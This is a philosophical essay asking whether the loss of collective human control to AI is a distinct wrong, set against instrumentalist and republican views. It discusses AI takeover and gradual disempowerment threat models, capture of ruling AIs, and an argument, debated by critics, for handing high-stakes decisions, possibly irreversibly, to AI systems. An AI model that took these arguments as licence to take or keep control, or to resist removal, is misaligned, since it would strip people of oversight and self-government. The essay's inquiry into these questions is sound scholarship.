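# Is the Loss of Collective Human Control to AI a Distinct Kind of Wrong?

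## What mass disempowerment is, and what would make it a distinct wrong

Mass disempowerment happens when people across a whole population lose power that they had or would otherwise have had. In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), this is mostly power over common affairs, such as what the law allows, what the state spends and where investment goes. Much of the writing on it is about how such a loss might happen and how to prevent it. Moral and political philosophers also ask what would be wrong with it. Many people would probably end up poorer, less safe or less free, and those losses would be reason enough to object. It is less clear whether there would still be reason to object if everyone did fine.

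Imagine a rich country some decades from now. AI systems write the budget and the laws and direct most investment, and they do it well. Hospitals have no waiting lists, crime is low, and the public dividend that most people live on rises every year. Parliament can still hold debates and send the systems its opinions, which they weigh along with other information. But neither parliament nor the courts nor a referendum can change any part of the budget or repeal a law, and nobody can replace the systems or switch them off. Most residents would struggle to name any way in which their daily lives had got worse.

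*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this contented country, which it calls "relative disempowerment". Human labour's share of national income falls towards zero, and people live on capital, state redistribution or a basic income. The economy booms, but people have less and less part in economic decisions. The paper counts this as an enormous loss even if quality of life never falls below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. It does not treat the comfort as secure, since a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to keep its citizens represented. It also describes "absolute disempowerment", in which people cannot meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper. The contented country is therefore a possibility rather than a forecast, and it is useful here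 because it removes the obvious complaints.

### Three senses of disempowerment

The residents of the contented country have lost power in some senses and kept it in others. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

Domination is a kind of power over someone, which one person has to the extent that she can get another to do what he otherwise would not. Such power need not disempower anybody. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and to help their careers. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over people, and stays mostly neutral on what makes it illegitimate. An example would be AI systems that ran the army and the banks and could make anyone work, move house or keep quiet,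 regardless of that person's interests. Republican political philosophers define domination more precisely, as being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the other ever uses it. By this definition, the people of the contented country are dominated even though the systems bully no one, and Robert Sparrow has argued that people should want to avoid even unused power of this kind.

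Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a decent daily life, which includes getting food and shelter, having company and finding something worth doing. AI-run firms might outbid households for land, water and electricity until ordinary people could not afford a home. Nobody has to order this. Bales notes that many systems, each taking a little, could together leave people short of what they need.

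Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it can occur without incapacitation. In Bales's example, people keep the Earth and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it in which humans have no say. Nobody has lost the means to a good life, but humanity has lost its influence over nearly everything that will happen from then on. The same is true on a smaller scale in the contented country, where each resident can build a good life but all of them together cannot change a line of the budget.

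Some readers would not call the galactic case disempowerment. Bales leaves this partly open because he suspects that whether people use the word depends on whether they already think the situation is bad. He also mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is undesirable, remarking only that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democratic public's. His three senses therefore distinguish kinds of loss but don't establish which losses wrong anyone.

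Bales defines disenfranchisement as something that happens to the human species as a whole. If a single human dictator steered civilisation by whim, a human would still be steering it, so the definition would not apply, even though some eight billion people would have no more say than the residents of the contented country.

Writers on AI describe three routes to such losses. AI systems might seize power for themselves, which is the takeover in Bales's title. A few people might use AI to seize power, a danger that Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines. Or people might gradually lose influence without any seizure of power, as firms and governments replace them with AI through many small, individually reasonable decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms that such gradual scenarios rely on.

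### Losing a say together

The dictator's subjects and the contented residents have both lost collective self-governance, also called collective self-government. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines this as "the capacity and ongoing act of deciding collectively how to govern one's community", where the community may be a neighbourhood, a state or human society at large. The word "disenfranchisement", in its species-wide sense, does not capture this shared loss.

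Chan and colleagues describe two ways a community can lose collective control. First, power may diffuse away from all humans. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system outright, or many separate bodies might each delegate a little more because each benefits from delegating and sees too little danger in its own share to hold back. Second, power may concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", a loose circle of software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who control the algorithms that others depend on. More capable systems would let that circle extend its algorithms to work that algorithms could not yet do in 2023, such as running a business or setting national economic policy. Chan and colleagues stress that ceding power to machines is not inevitable, because humans must decide to do it.

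They also say that a self-governing community needs to know why decisions come out as they do. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls this the publicity requirement and argues that consent loses its moral effect when it isn't met. A resident of the contented country might understand the reasons for this year's hospital budget without knowing what thirty-year plan it belongs to.

Chan and colleagues wrote for a research community that had studied at length how automated decisions disempower individuals, and they made a real contribution by extending the discussion to groups. Their paper is a survey of harms to anticipate, and it neither shows nor tries to show that a group's loss is anything more than its members' losses. The paper's definition is more useful for that question than the survey, because it has two parts and one can be true without the other. A people might give up the practice of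 deciding things together but keep the capacity to resume it.

### Bad outcomes, harms and wrongs

Calling any of this a wrong is a more specific claim than calling it bad. An outcome is bad if it is worse than some alternative, even if it has no culprit or victim, as when lightning starts a fire that destroys a forest nobody has ever seen. A harm is a serious setback to someone's interests, but it may wrong no one. For example, a doctor with forty casualties and one operating theatre may leave a patient untreated because she can save others. A wrong, in the sense that matters most here, is a relation between two parties. One wrongs the other, who then has a complaint that bystanders do not have.

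A well-known example suggests that a wrong can occur without harm. In Arthur Ripstein's version, a man lets himself into a stranger's house while the owner is out, naps in the bed and leaves everything as he found it. The owner never learns of it and is no worse off, but most people think he has a complaint. If they are right, we can't find every wrong by adding up losses, and the contented country might be a similar case, with a whole population in the owner's position.

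Philosophers disagree about how much the example proves. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* considers the view, named by David Owens, that an act wrongs a person because it goes against one of that person's interests. It argues that harmless wrongs, which look like counterexamples, threaten this view only if one also accepts a substantial further assumption about how interests and wrongs relate. Joseph Raz, in a passage Tahzib quotes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, holds that one can harm a person by denying him what is due to him, and that it is a mistake to confine harm to leaving people worse off than they were before. By that standard, the napper may have done harm.

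How we define harm affects what we conclude about the contented country. Suppose each resident is due a say in the laws she lives under. In Raz's usage, taking that say away harms her, so it counts among her individual losses. Once we count this loss for every resident, it may seem that no further wrong remains. But if we count only losses that make her life go less well, losing her say is not included, and it looks like a further wrong. An argument can therefore seem to find a wrong beyond individual losses when it has only narrowed what counts as an individual loss.

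To test fairly whether mass disempowerment is a distinct wrong, we have to count every loss that can be described separately for each person, including her lost vote, and see what is left. There is at least one reason to suspect that some wrong might remain. No resident ever had the power to set the budget. Each had one vote among millions, which was worth very little by itself, but together they could vote a government out. It is not obvious whether the loss of that collective power is just the sum of millions of lost votes.

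A wrong in the relational sense also seems to need someone who commits it, which is awkward for gradual disempowerment in particular.

### What "different in kind" can mean

People who feel that losing collective control differs in kind from losing money or safety may have any of four logically separate claims in mind.

They may mean that there is a distinct wrong, one that remains after all the individual losses are counted. On its own this claim is modest, because the remaining wrong could be slight, as the complaint against the napper is.

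People who call mass disempowerment a distinct wrong may mean that the victim is a group. Suppose an orchestra disbands and every player finds a better post. The orchestra itself has lost something only if groups can have interests or claims of their own; otherwise, only its players and audience can lose anything. Someone who denies that groups have such interests or claims can still think there is a loss beyond those counted person by person. Equality between citizens, for instance, is a relation among individuals, and a list of what each person has lost may leave it out.

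A much stronger claim is that no benefit, not even a very large rise in health or wealth, could make up for the loss of self-government. Most parents think this way about their children. They would not give up a child for any sum, and would think that anyone who offered had misunderstood something. Someone can reject this claim and still believe that the loss is a distinct wrong, just as someone can believe that a stranger who breaks into a cottage to phone for an ambulance infringes the owner's rights but should do it anyway.

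The fourth claim concerns permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of regaining it. A permanent loss is also a very long series of yearly losses, so it may differ from a temporary loss only in size. Showing that it differs in kind takes further argument.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the next. Kulveit and colleagues call the end point of their scenario an existential catastrophe because humanity's loss of power would be permanent and might well lead to extinction. Permanence and the risk of extinction are serious reasons for alarm, but they don't show that a comfortable society that lost control of its affairs for fifty years and then regained it would have been wronged in the meantime.

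### The equal-welfare case

The clearest way to look for a distinct wrong is to compare two societies that differ in who governs but not in welfare. The two are the same size. One governs itself about as well as a decent democracy does, and AI systems govern the other. Each person in the self-governing society has a counterpart in the other whose whole life goes exactly as well, in health, income, safety, friendship, achievement and enjoyment. Is anything wrong in the AI-governed society that is not wrong in the self-governing one?

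Suppose the n members of each society have lifetime welfare w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. If a society's value depends only on that list, so that V = f(w₁, …, wₙ), then the two societies are equally good, because their lists are identical. This holds whether f is a sum, an average or a formula that favours the worst off. Anyone who judges the AI-governed society worse has to say either that V depends on something besides welfare, or that the lists were never really equal because taking part in self-rule is itself part of a good life. The second claim may be true, but it does not settle the matter. We can imagine giving the people under AI rule more of some other good until their lives are equally good, and then ask again whether their society is worse. Only someone who thinks that no benefit can compensate for losing self-rule has grounds to deny that their lives could be made equally good.

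Risk and manipulation can both spoil the comparison. People who try to imagine a benevolent ruler tend to keep worrying that it will turn on them, and their verdict then reflects the chance of future misery. So the AI in this case governs well for as long as the comparison runs. It must still be able to govern badly, because on the republican definition domination depends on what a ruler *could* do. As for manipulation, Bales observes that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly, by shaping what humans believe and want. If a ruler kept people happy by adjusting their wishes, the welfare figures would be hard to trust, so the residents' contentment must be their own.

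The case has four variants:

1. The AI ruler is removable. The population can dismiss it or take any decision back by an ordinary vote, and so far has not wanted to.
2. The AI ruler is irremovable. This is the contented country.
3. The AI ruler is irremovable, but the people voted for it. A large majority chose it in a fair and well-informed referendum, knowing that they could never reverse the choice.
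4. The irremovable ruler is a committee of seven human beings, whom nobody elected and who govern exactly as well as the AI does.

The word "removable" is important here. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares AI systems with a US president who takes more risks than the public likes. Voters can remove the president and other elected bodies can check him, whereas AI systems may face little democratic oversight and may act in ways that outsiders cannot follow. A legal power to dismiss AI systems would not solve this problem by itself, because formal authority can persist after effective influence has gone, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out.

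*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on people authorising it conditionally, and that their authorisation stops being conditional once they regard a system as superintelligent, because nobody then seems qualified to resist its judgement. If that is right, a removable AI ruler might not stay removable for long. People would still have the legal right to vote it out, but no one would feel entitled to use it. The removable variant therefore has to include a population that understands its ruler well enough to judge it and would act on that judgement. How people could do this with a ruler far more capable than themselves is largely unexplored. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds no established literature that directly addresses a bounded governing role for a superintelligence.

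With that settled, each variant differs from the contented country in one feature. Someone who objects to the irremovable AI ruler but not to the removable one is objecting to the loss of control, not to government by machine as such. In the terms of Chan and colleagues, she minds losing the capacity for self-government more than ceasing to practice it. The referendum adds consent without changing the ruler.

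In the committee case, seven people rule instead of the AI. To match the AI, they must be just as hard to remove. Human rulers have never quite been that secure, since even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. Forethought argues that a sufficiently advanced AI workforce would end that dependence and could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, so the case assumes that the seven have one. Humanity then keeps its influence over civilisation, in Bales's sense, because seven humans have it. Everyone else has as little say as in the contented country, and anyone who thinks the AI is the worse ruler must explain what those millions gain from the seven being human.

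## The view that only the effects on individuals count

On one view, those millions gain nothing. If every resident's life would go equally well under the seven, the AI or a democracy, then nobody has lost anything that matters, and it makes no moral difference who rules. This view combines a claim about what has value with a claim about what political power is for.

Value individualism is the claim that only what affects individual lives matters morally. McTaggart (1908), in *The Individualism of Value*, held that only conscious beings and their states have value. He was answering G. E. Moore, who thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. If McTaggart is right, a constitution or a long tradition of self-rule is valuable only for what it does for the people who live with it. He added that a person's state can have value without her knowing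 that it does. An individualist can therefore hold that the residents of the contented country have lost something even if they say they haven't, but she has to show how the loss makes somebody's life worse.

Value individualism is compatible with individual rights. *A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism* argues from the value of each individual's life to strict rights, though it uses the phrase "value individualism" differently, to mean that each person has reason to pursue her own well-being. If each resident had a right to a share in ruling, taking that share away would wrong her no matter how well her life went.

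Instrumentalists about democracy deny that anyone has such a right. They hold that a society should have whatever political system would produce the best results, judged by impartial moral principles. Richard Arneson's *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) opens with a line from a Brecht play, that "things belong to people who are good for them". His *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) treats every regime as a tool, which we should judge entirely by its consequences compared with those of the alternatives. To defend an undemocratic regime for Canada, he says, we would only have to show that it would do slightly better than any alternative, even if it did badly. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, he argues that a legitimate democratic government has the right to rule because it produces better consequences for people over time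 than any feasible alternative.

Arneson's main example is a party of five strangers stuck high on a mountain, who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers who have guided others out of trouble, and two have never climbed. The two propose that all five vote on the route, since every decision affects all five equally. The three refuse and, being stronger, impose their own decisions. Arneson sides with the three. He thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision when her taking part makes it worse and imposes serious, avoidable harm on other people. He then changes the story to test whether there is a weak right to vote when there is no emergency. He makes the slope gentler, so that a mistake means broken bones or an extra night in the cold, and he makes the mountain so tall that the five spend their whole lives descending it. He still finds no right to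 vote. He also doesn't think this is paternalism, because the three are protecting the other people on the rope, and the novices could be free to go down alone.

A thought experiment adds a duty to obey. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and the sunbathers have a duty to help. Only the few with lifeguard training can organise a rescue in time, so the others can do their duty only by following the lifeguards' orders. Joseph Raz based a general account of authority on the similar idea that rulers earn obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do.

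The mountain example favors Arneson's argument in two ways. Everyone on the mountain wants to get down alive, so they only have to decide how, whereas citizens often disagree about goals. The guides are also roped to the novices and would fall too if they chose a bad route, which gives the novices a reason for trust that the subjects of an AI might lack. A reader replying to an essay in Forethought's newsletter asked how anyone could trust an AI to value life properly when it has no body and does not risk extinction. An instrumentalist can accept both points, since both are about how well the rulers would decide.

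Arneson favours democracy on instrumental grounds, and he doesn't conclude that the able have a right to rule. Rule by experts might produce better laws and still leave people worse off, for instance because having the vote makes people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate. In that case, the experts' knowledge would give them no claim to power. Likewise, a superintelligent AI would have no right to govern just because it knew more than everyone else.

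### What control protects

Someone who accepts both claims can still condemn most of the disempowerment that people worry about. John Stuart Mill gave the classic reason, which is that rulers must take more people's interests into account when each person has a share of political power (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Democracy*). Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians there must answer to the hungry. After Black Americans regained the vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state. Economists have argued that democracy promotes growth.

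All of this evidence is confounded, because countries with free elections differ from countries without them in many other ways, and other civil-rights laws changed in the United States at about the same time as the voting law. But the mechanism is easy to understand, and it gives an individualist ample reason to object to a coup or a slow drift into dependence on AI. Kulveit and colleagues raise a worry of this kind about a state funded by taxes on AI profits.

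In Sen's account, politicians feed the hungry because they would otherwise lose office. A ruler who would feed them anyway doesn't need that threat. The historical record is therefore a good reason to distrust rulers with interests of their own, but a much weaker reason to distrust an AI that cared about everyone, if people could build one and know that they had. It gives no reason for distrust in the equal-welfare case, where the AI is assumed to govern well.

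An instrumentalist also has to weigh the many examples of bad democratic government in the record. Plato complained that politicians win office by flattering people who know little about governing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites extensive modern evidence that voters are poorly informed and reason in ways that protect their existing loyalties.

### The arithmetic of one vote

No resident of the contented country ever had much power to lose, and we can work out roughly how little. Take an election between two candidates and let n be the number of other voters, an even number. Suppose each of them is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. One more vote decides the result only if the others tie, and the chance of a tie is

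C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ ≈ √(2/(πn))

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick half the voters. For a million voters this comes to about 0.0008, or one in 1,250.

A single vote is most likely to decide the election when each of the other voters is equally likely to choose either candidate. If each instead has probability p of voting for the first candidate, we have to multiply the result by (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). At p = 0.51, 4p(1 − p) is 0.9996, but raising it to the 500,000th power gives about 10⁻⁸⁷. The chance that one vote decides the election is then about 10⁻⁹⁰. You would be far more likely to pick out one particular atom at random from the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe.

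Nobody knows the lean of an electorate that precisely, and allowing for uncertainty makes the figure less absurd. If the lean is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 55 per cent, the chance is about one in 100,000. A person who lost that chance would still lose very little. A participant in the Forethought discussion drew the instrumentalist's conclusion that democracy is better than dictatorship mainly because it governs better, since one person's ability to affect the government approaches zero in any populous democracy.

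The same arithmetic supports one of the oldest arguments for democracy. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, assumes that one of two options is correct and that each voter, independently, is more likely than not to pick it. With a million voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the chance that the majority is wrong is below 10⁻⁸⁸, even though each voter is almost certain to make no difference. If real elections were like that, even a superintelligent ruler could hardly improve on a referendum. But voters influence one another and share biases, and critics doubt that real democracies often meet the theorem's conditions.

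When an AI takes over, each resident loses almost no influence, while the electorate loses all its control. But individual chances of deciding the result can't be shares of the group's control, because their total can vary enormously while the control stays the same. With an evenly divided electorate of a million, the chances of casting the deciding vote add up to about 800. With a lean of 51 per cent, they add up to 10⁻⁸⁴. The electorate has just as much control in both cases, since whoever the majority prefers will govern. So even if the individual losses add up to nearly nothing, it doesn't follow that the sum has left out a large loss and that value individualism is false.

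An individualist also doesn't have to add up each person's influence. If the people of a town build a flood wall with one sandbag each, no single bag matters. But if someone removes the whole wall, every household loses its protection, and we can describe that loss one household at a time. Similarly, each resident has an interest in the population being able to dismiss a bad government, even if her own vote never makes the difference or she is too young to vote.

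This reply seems right to me as far as it goes. The arithmetic does not refute value individualism, but it does show what kind of interest an individualist has in mind. People want the wall because they don't want to drown, and where the river never rises they would be no worse off without it. In the equal-welfare case the AI never governs badly, so an individualist has to say that losing control of it either did not harm the residents or harmed them only in ways that other goods have already made up for. Some philosophers would reject this accounting from the start, because they think that certain goods belong to people only together and don't divide into individual interests.

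### Adelstein's case for handing over

Instrumentalism can also lead away from democracy. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the fullest recent argument for a hand-over. It argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments for doing so. Matthew Adelstein wrote it under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

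Adelstein's case starts with a low opinion of human rule. Nearly every past society oppressed some group or waged needless wars, and it would be surprising if ours were the first to avoid grave moral error. Even learning the truth may not help much, because people who decide that eating meat is wrong often go on eating it. Adelstein thinks the suffering of wild animals may be one of today's great errors. A future one might be neglecting digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), if they are possible.

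He then argues that errors of this kind could waste almost all possible value. He compares a world that people or AIs have optimised according to the right values, a world optimised according to a compromise between reasonable moral views, and an unguided world, which he expects if humans stay in charge. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, human rule would achieve less than one per cent of the possible value.

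His example from population ethics makes the figures look less arbitrary. Totalists want as much total welfare as possible, which might mean creating vast numbers of lives that are barely worth living. On critical-level views, adding a life makes the world better only if that life's welfare is above some threshold. A universe that totalists consider ideal might therefore be worse than an empty one on a critical-level view. Philosophers who have spent careers on the question disagree, and whoever settles distant galaxies will have to act on some answer.

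Adelstein argues that AIs could do better than humans in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim to make AIs compassionate and honest, whereas humans evolved without any such aim. He would accept AIs advising human decision-makers only as a temporary arrangement. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which would not improve them, and he thinks people would be most likely to veto the advice they most needed. Before humans hand over control, he wants strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, proof that they are talented at philosophy, stable preferences that still respond to argument, and a record of good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company.

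Adelstein also responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity. He replies that humans could keep the solar system and a generous share of other resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest. He adds that almost everyone who ever lives may be a digital mind, so keeping all power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than it protected. Giving those minds votes would be liberal, and because they would be so numerous, it would also give them control over nearly every decision. He finds it plausible that taking part in democracy has only instrumental value, and points out that few people object to denying children the vote. Even if participation does matter in itself, he thinks the gains would far outweigh its loss, because he expects at least billions of beings to benefit for each human who loses a say.

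That final reply implies that losing a say is a loss, since the benefits to billions of people are supposed to outweigh it. The loss could be a distinct wrong that we ought to accept, like the break-in at the cottage. Only the claim that participation has purely instrumental value rules out a distinct wrong, and Adelstein says he can't discuss the literature on that claim in detail. He also describes elected representatives as another kind of hand-over, but this comparison leaves out voters' ability to dismiss them.

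The case that a hand-over is justified on balance depends on people being able to recognise whether they have built a good moral philosopher. Adelstein suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing tests. Arneson, writing about human experts, thought we had no idea how to construct a neutral test of who is good at identifying justice, as opposed to who is clever and well informed. The difficulty would be greater with a mind whose philosophy was beyond our own. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubted that AIs could evaluate one another's reasoning well enough to overcome it.

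### Who holds the keys

The most serious reply to Adelstein in the Forethought discussion is that if AIs ran every institution, whoever could rewrite the AIs would control every institution. States and companies can rewrite an AI system's whole character, a kind of control that nobody yet has over a person. The critic also argued that giving digital minds the vote would be no safer, because the powerful would produce huge numbers of such minds to vote in their creators' interests.

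Adelstein answered that he favours handing over control only to AIs that are smart, reflective and virtuous. AIs under the sway of a giant company presumably wouldn't be virtuous. If a state made the AIs virtuous, he couldn't see what would be bad about letting them make the decisions. The critic replied that a company might make its AIs virtuous to win people's trust, then take control of the AIs after the hand-over.

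I think the critic has the stronger argument. People who examine an AI carefully can learn, at best, what it is like on the day they give it power, but someone with access to it could change it later. To guard against this, Adelstein's essay proposes that an international project could build the ruling AIs, or that governments could require leading models from rival companies to agree before acting, so that no company could get its way alone. The critic doubted this would be enough, since only a few firms would need to conspire. He also claimed that, given enough time, the chance of capture approaches 100 per cent. That is true if the yearly risk stays constant, but not if it falls quickly. If the risk were one per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed two per cent. So a defender of hand-over needs safeguards that keep getting better, and it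 isn't clear who could improve them once the AIs were in charge.

All of this is an argument within instrumentalism. Both sides are asking how people would fare.

### The decline of the aristocracy

Adelstein's argument depends on AIs having excellent values. Matthew Barnett, a frequent contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks human decline could be acceptable even if their values fall short of that. In January 2025, commenting on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, he compared humanity's position with that of the European aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power, and few people now regret it. Because the economy was growing, they could lose power without becoming poorer, and the growth made most other people better off. Barnett thinks AIs with their own goals could likewise trade peacefully with humans. If the AIs' interests also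 matter morally, their gains count too.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would happily grant AIs some control of the future, just as he would to human children who didn't share his exact values. He had complained in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that "disempowerment" can cover a world in which humans receive under one per cent of income but live very well.

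Other commenters asked what humans would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, and could live as retirees do now, on savings and investments. Humans could grow much richer this way while their share of the world's capital shrank. Suppose humans and AIs each start with half of that capital and reinvest all their returns, and that humans earn 3 per cent a year and AIs 5 per cent. After a century humans are about nineteen times richer than when they started, but their share has fallen to about an eighth. They would live very well if the law still protected their savings, but by then AIs may have more influence over the law than humans do. One commenter asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* forecasts that humans are unlikely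 to survive for long after ceding power in this way.

The history also supports Barnett's comparison better in some countries than in others. British aristocrats mostly kept their lives and many kept their land, while many Russian aristocrats lost both. Even in Britain, the aristocrats lost their privileges over other people but kept an equal vote, whereas the residents of the contented country have no such share in ruling. The aristocrats' position was closer to that of humans who each had one vote in an electorate made up mostly of AIs. A reader of Adelstein's essay suggested that the humans might not notice any difference between that arrangement and enlightened despotism by a single AI. If they fared equally well under both, an individualist would conclude that the difference didn't matter.

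### Keeping a way back

The risks of capture and of mistaken values both give an instrumentalist a reason to want a reversible hand-over. Suppose an AI ruler governs well but has a one per cent chance each year of turning bad. If nobody can remove it, it has a 63 per cent chance of turning bad within a century, and the bad rule then never ends. If people can notice the change and install an equally good replacement within five years, they will spend only about one year in twenty under bad rule. The power to remove the AI is therefore very valuable, but only because of its effects.

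Adelstein agrees up to a point. He would like humans to have a legal way to take back control if a hand-over happens early, something like a constitutional convention. But he doesn't accept that human rule is the cautious default, because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On Forethought's podcast, he and Moorhouse discussed the opposite policy of "tying ourselves to the mast", in which humans would give up in advance the power to take back control.

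His own argument gives him some reason to prefer a handover that people cannot revoke. If people ignore good moral advice when it is strange or costly, they will be most tempted to recall the AIs just when the AIs act on it, and a power of recall would then be like a beginner's veto over Carlsen's moves. A slow procedure with a high threshold would keep a passing mood from ending the arrangement, while still letting people respond to a captured or corrupted ruler. There is also a reason to keep some power of recall, since people who recall a good AI by mistake can usually hand power over again later, whereas people who have irreversibly empowered a bad one may get no second chance.

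Even people who felt entitled to recall an AI might no longer be able to govern without it. Officials who had spent thirty years approving an AI's budgets might be unable to write one themselves, and no one would find out as long as the AI did well. To keep a hand-over reversible, people would probably have to keep doing some of the governing and accept slightly worse hospitals or roads as a result.

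### Verdicts on the four variants

Someone who holds both value individualism and instrumentalism would find no distinct wrong in any of the four variants of the equal-welfare case. The people in each variant fare exactly as well as people who govern themselves, so nobody has a complaint. She would still care very much which variant anyone tries to build, because they carry different risks outside the thought experiment.

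In practice, she would choose the removable AI, for the same reasons that favour a reversible hand-over. Building the irremovable AI would be reckless unless its makers had extraordinary grounds for confidence. But if it governed well for as long as it ruled, she would say that its subjects had faced a terrible risk but had not been harmed.

On this view, the referendum makes no difference in itself. A large, well-informed majority is some evidence that people will like living under the AI, but it can't make a bad ruler acceptable, and it would be unnecessary if the AI were certain to rule well. Those who voted against may mind being on the losing side, but by stipulation they fare no worse.

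It also doesn't matter to her that the committee is human. In practice she would ask which was more likely to go wrong, seven people with ambitions and heirs or an AI that someone might take control of. McTaggart's view covers conscious beings of any kind, so if the AI were conscious, how well its life went would also count.

Many people will find it hard to believe that these societies are as good as a democracy. One reader answered Forethought's essay with a passage from the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi about a marsh pheasant that has to walk a hundred steps for a drink, yet would not want to live like a king in a cage, because its spirit would not thrive there. An individualist can accept all of this, because a pheasant whose spirit does not thrive has a worse life, and she already counts that as a loss. The example would challenge her view only if the pheasant thrived in the cage and still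 had grounds for complaint.

She can also attribute people's unease about the contented country to a lingering fear that its ruler will turn on them. That is plausible, but the fear would explain the unease equally well whether or not there was also something wrong with a safe ruler of this kind. One way to test whether fear of bad results is the whole explanation is to run experiments on whether people want to make decisions themselves even when they gain nothing by it.

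## The view that the wrong is domination

Republican political philosophers think the residents of the contented country can complain that they live as they like only because their ruler lets them. This complaint does not depend on fear or on how well their lives go. The republican tradition, which is unrelated to any modern party, goes back to ancient Rome, and the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive it. Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that *dominatio* was the Roman term for the relation of a master to a slave. A slave with an easy-going master might have done as he pleased every day, but the Romans would still have called him unfree because he acted only with his master's permission.

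### What counts as dominating power

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit says that one person has dominating power over another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other person is in a position to make. Interference includes locking a door, attaching a penalty to walking through it, or lying about what is on the other side. An employer who could sack a worker for her politics has dominating power over what she says, even if he lets her say what she likes at election time and so does not interfere with her.

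Pettit called power "arbitrary" when its holder can interfere or not at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected. Some readers took the word to mean "unjust", and Pettit has since replaced it with "uncontrolled". Lovett and Pettit explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that freedom, on this view, is the absence of such power, whether an individual or an organised group holds it.

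Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, shows how demanding this idea of freedom is by comparing it with two older ones. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants, so a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Isaiah Berlin thought that all of a person's options must be open, including those he doesn't want. Pettit also requires that no other agent have the power to close them. In the contented country most options are open, but another agent has that power.

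Interference isn't always domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise not to return it until a day after he asks for it. If the friend keeps the key tonight, the friend interferes, but on terms the drinker set. Keeping it out of spite, or even for the drinker's good, would be domination. Taxes and criminal laws also interfere with everyone, but Pettit thinks they leave citizens free as long as the citizens control the government.

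Lovett and Pettit say this control works at two levels. Citizens campaign, vote and challenge the government in court. They must also be able to resist a government that ignores all of that, so each of them needs to know that many others will back her if she protests. Otherwise citizens have only as much influence as the government chooses to allow. The parliament of the contented country has this kind of influence over the AI systems, which weigh its opinions along with other information.

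No society can protect everyone completely from everyone else, so republicans need to say how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, under which people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The protection has to cover the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house, changing jobs and owning things. The test concerns what people have reason to feel, since someone can live under another's power without knowing it.

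### Sparrow on friendly masters

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if people were lucky, intelligent computers might keep them as pets. Robert Sparrow took up the remark in 2023, arguing that making a superintelligence care about humans, which is the focus of most people who worry about superintelligence, would leave the power relation unchanged. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but can withdraw that freedom at will. People living under a friendly superintelligence would fail the eyeball test too. They would have reason to pander to it, and would find it hard to plan their lives while wondering how it might react.

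Sparrow rejects the reply that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary because it would interfere only in people's interests. He argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used in people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. He sees more promise in an AI that asks people what they want and then carries it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. But he holds that people must also be able to stop the AI if it fails to convince them, and that the final check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any such attempt.

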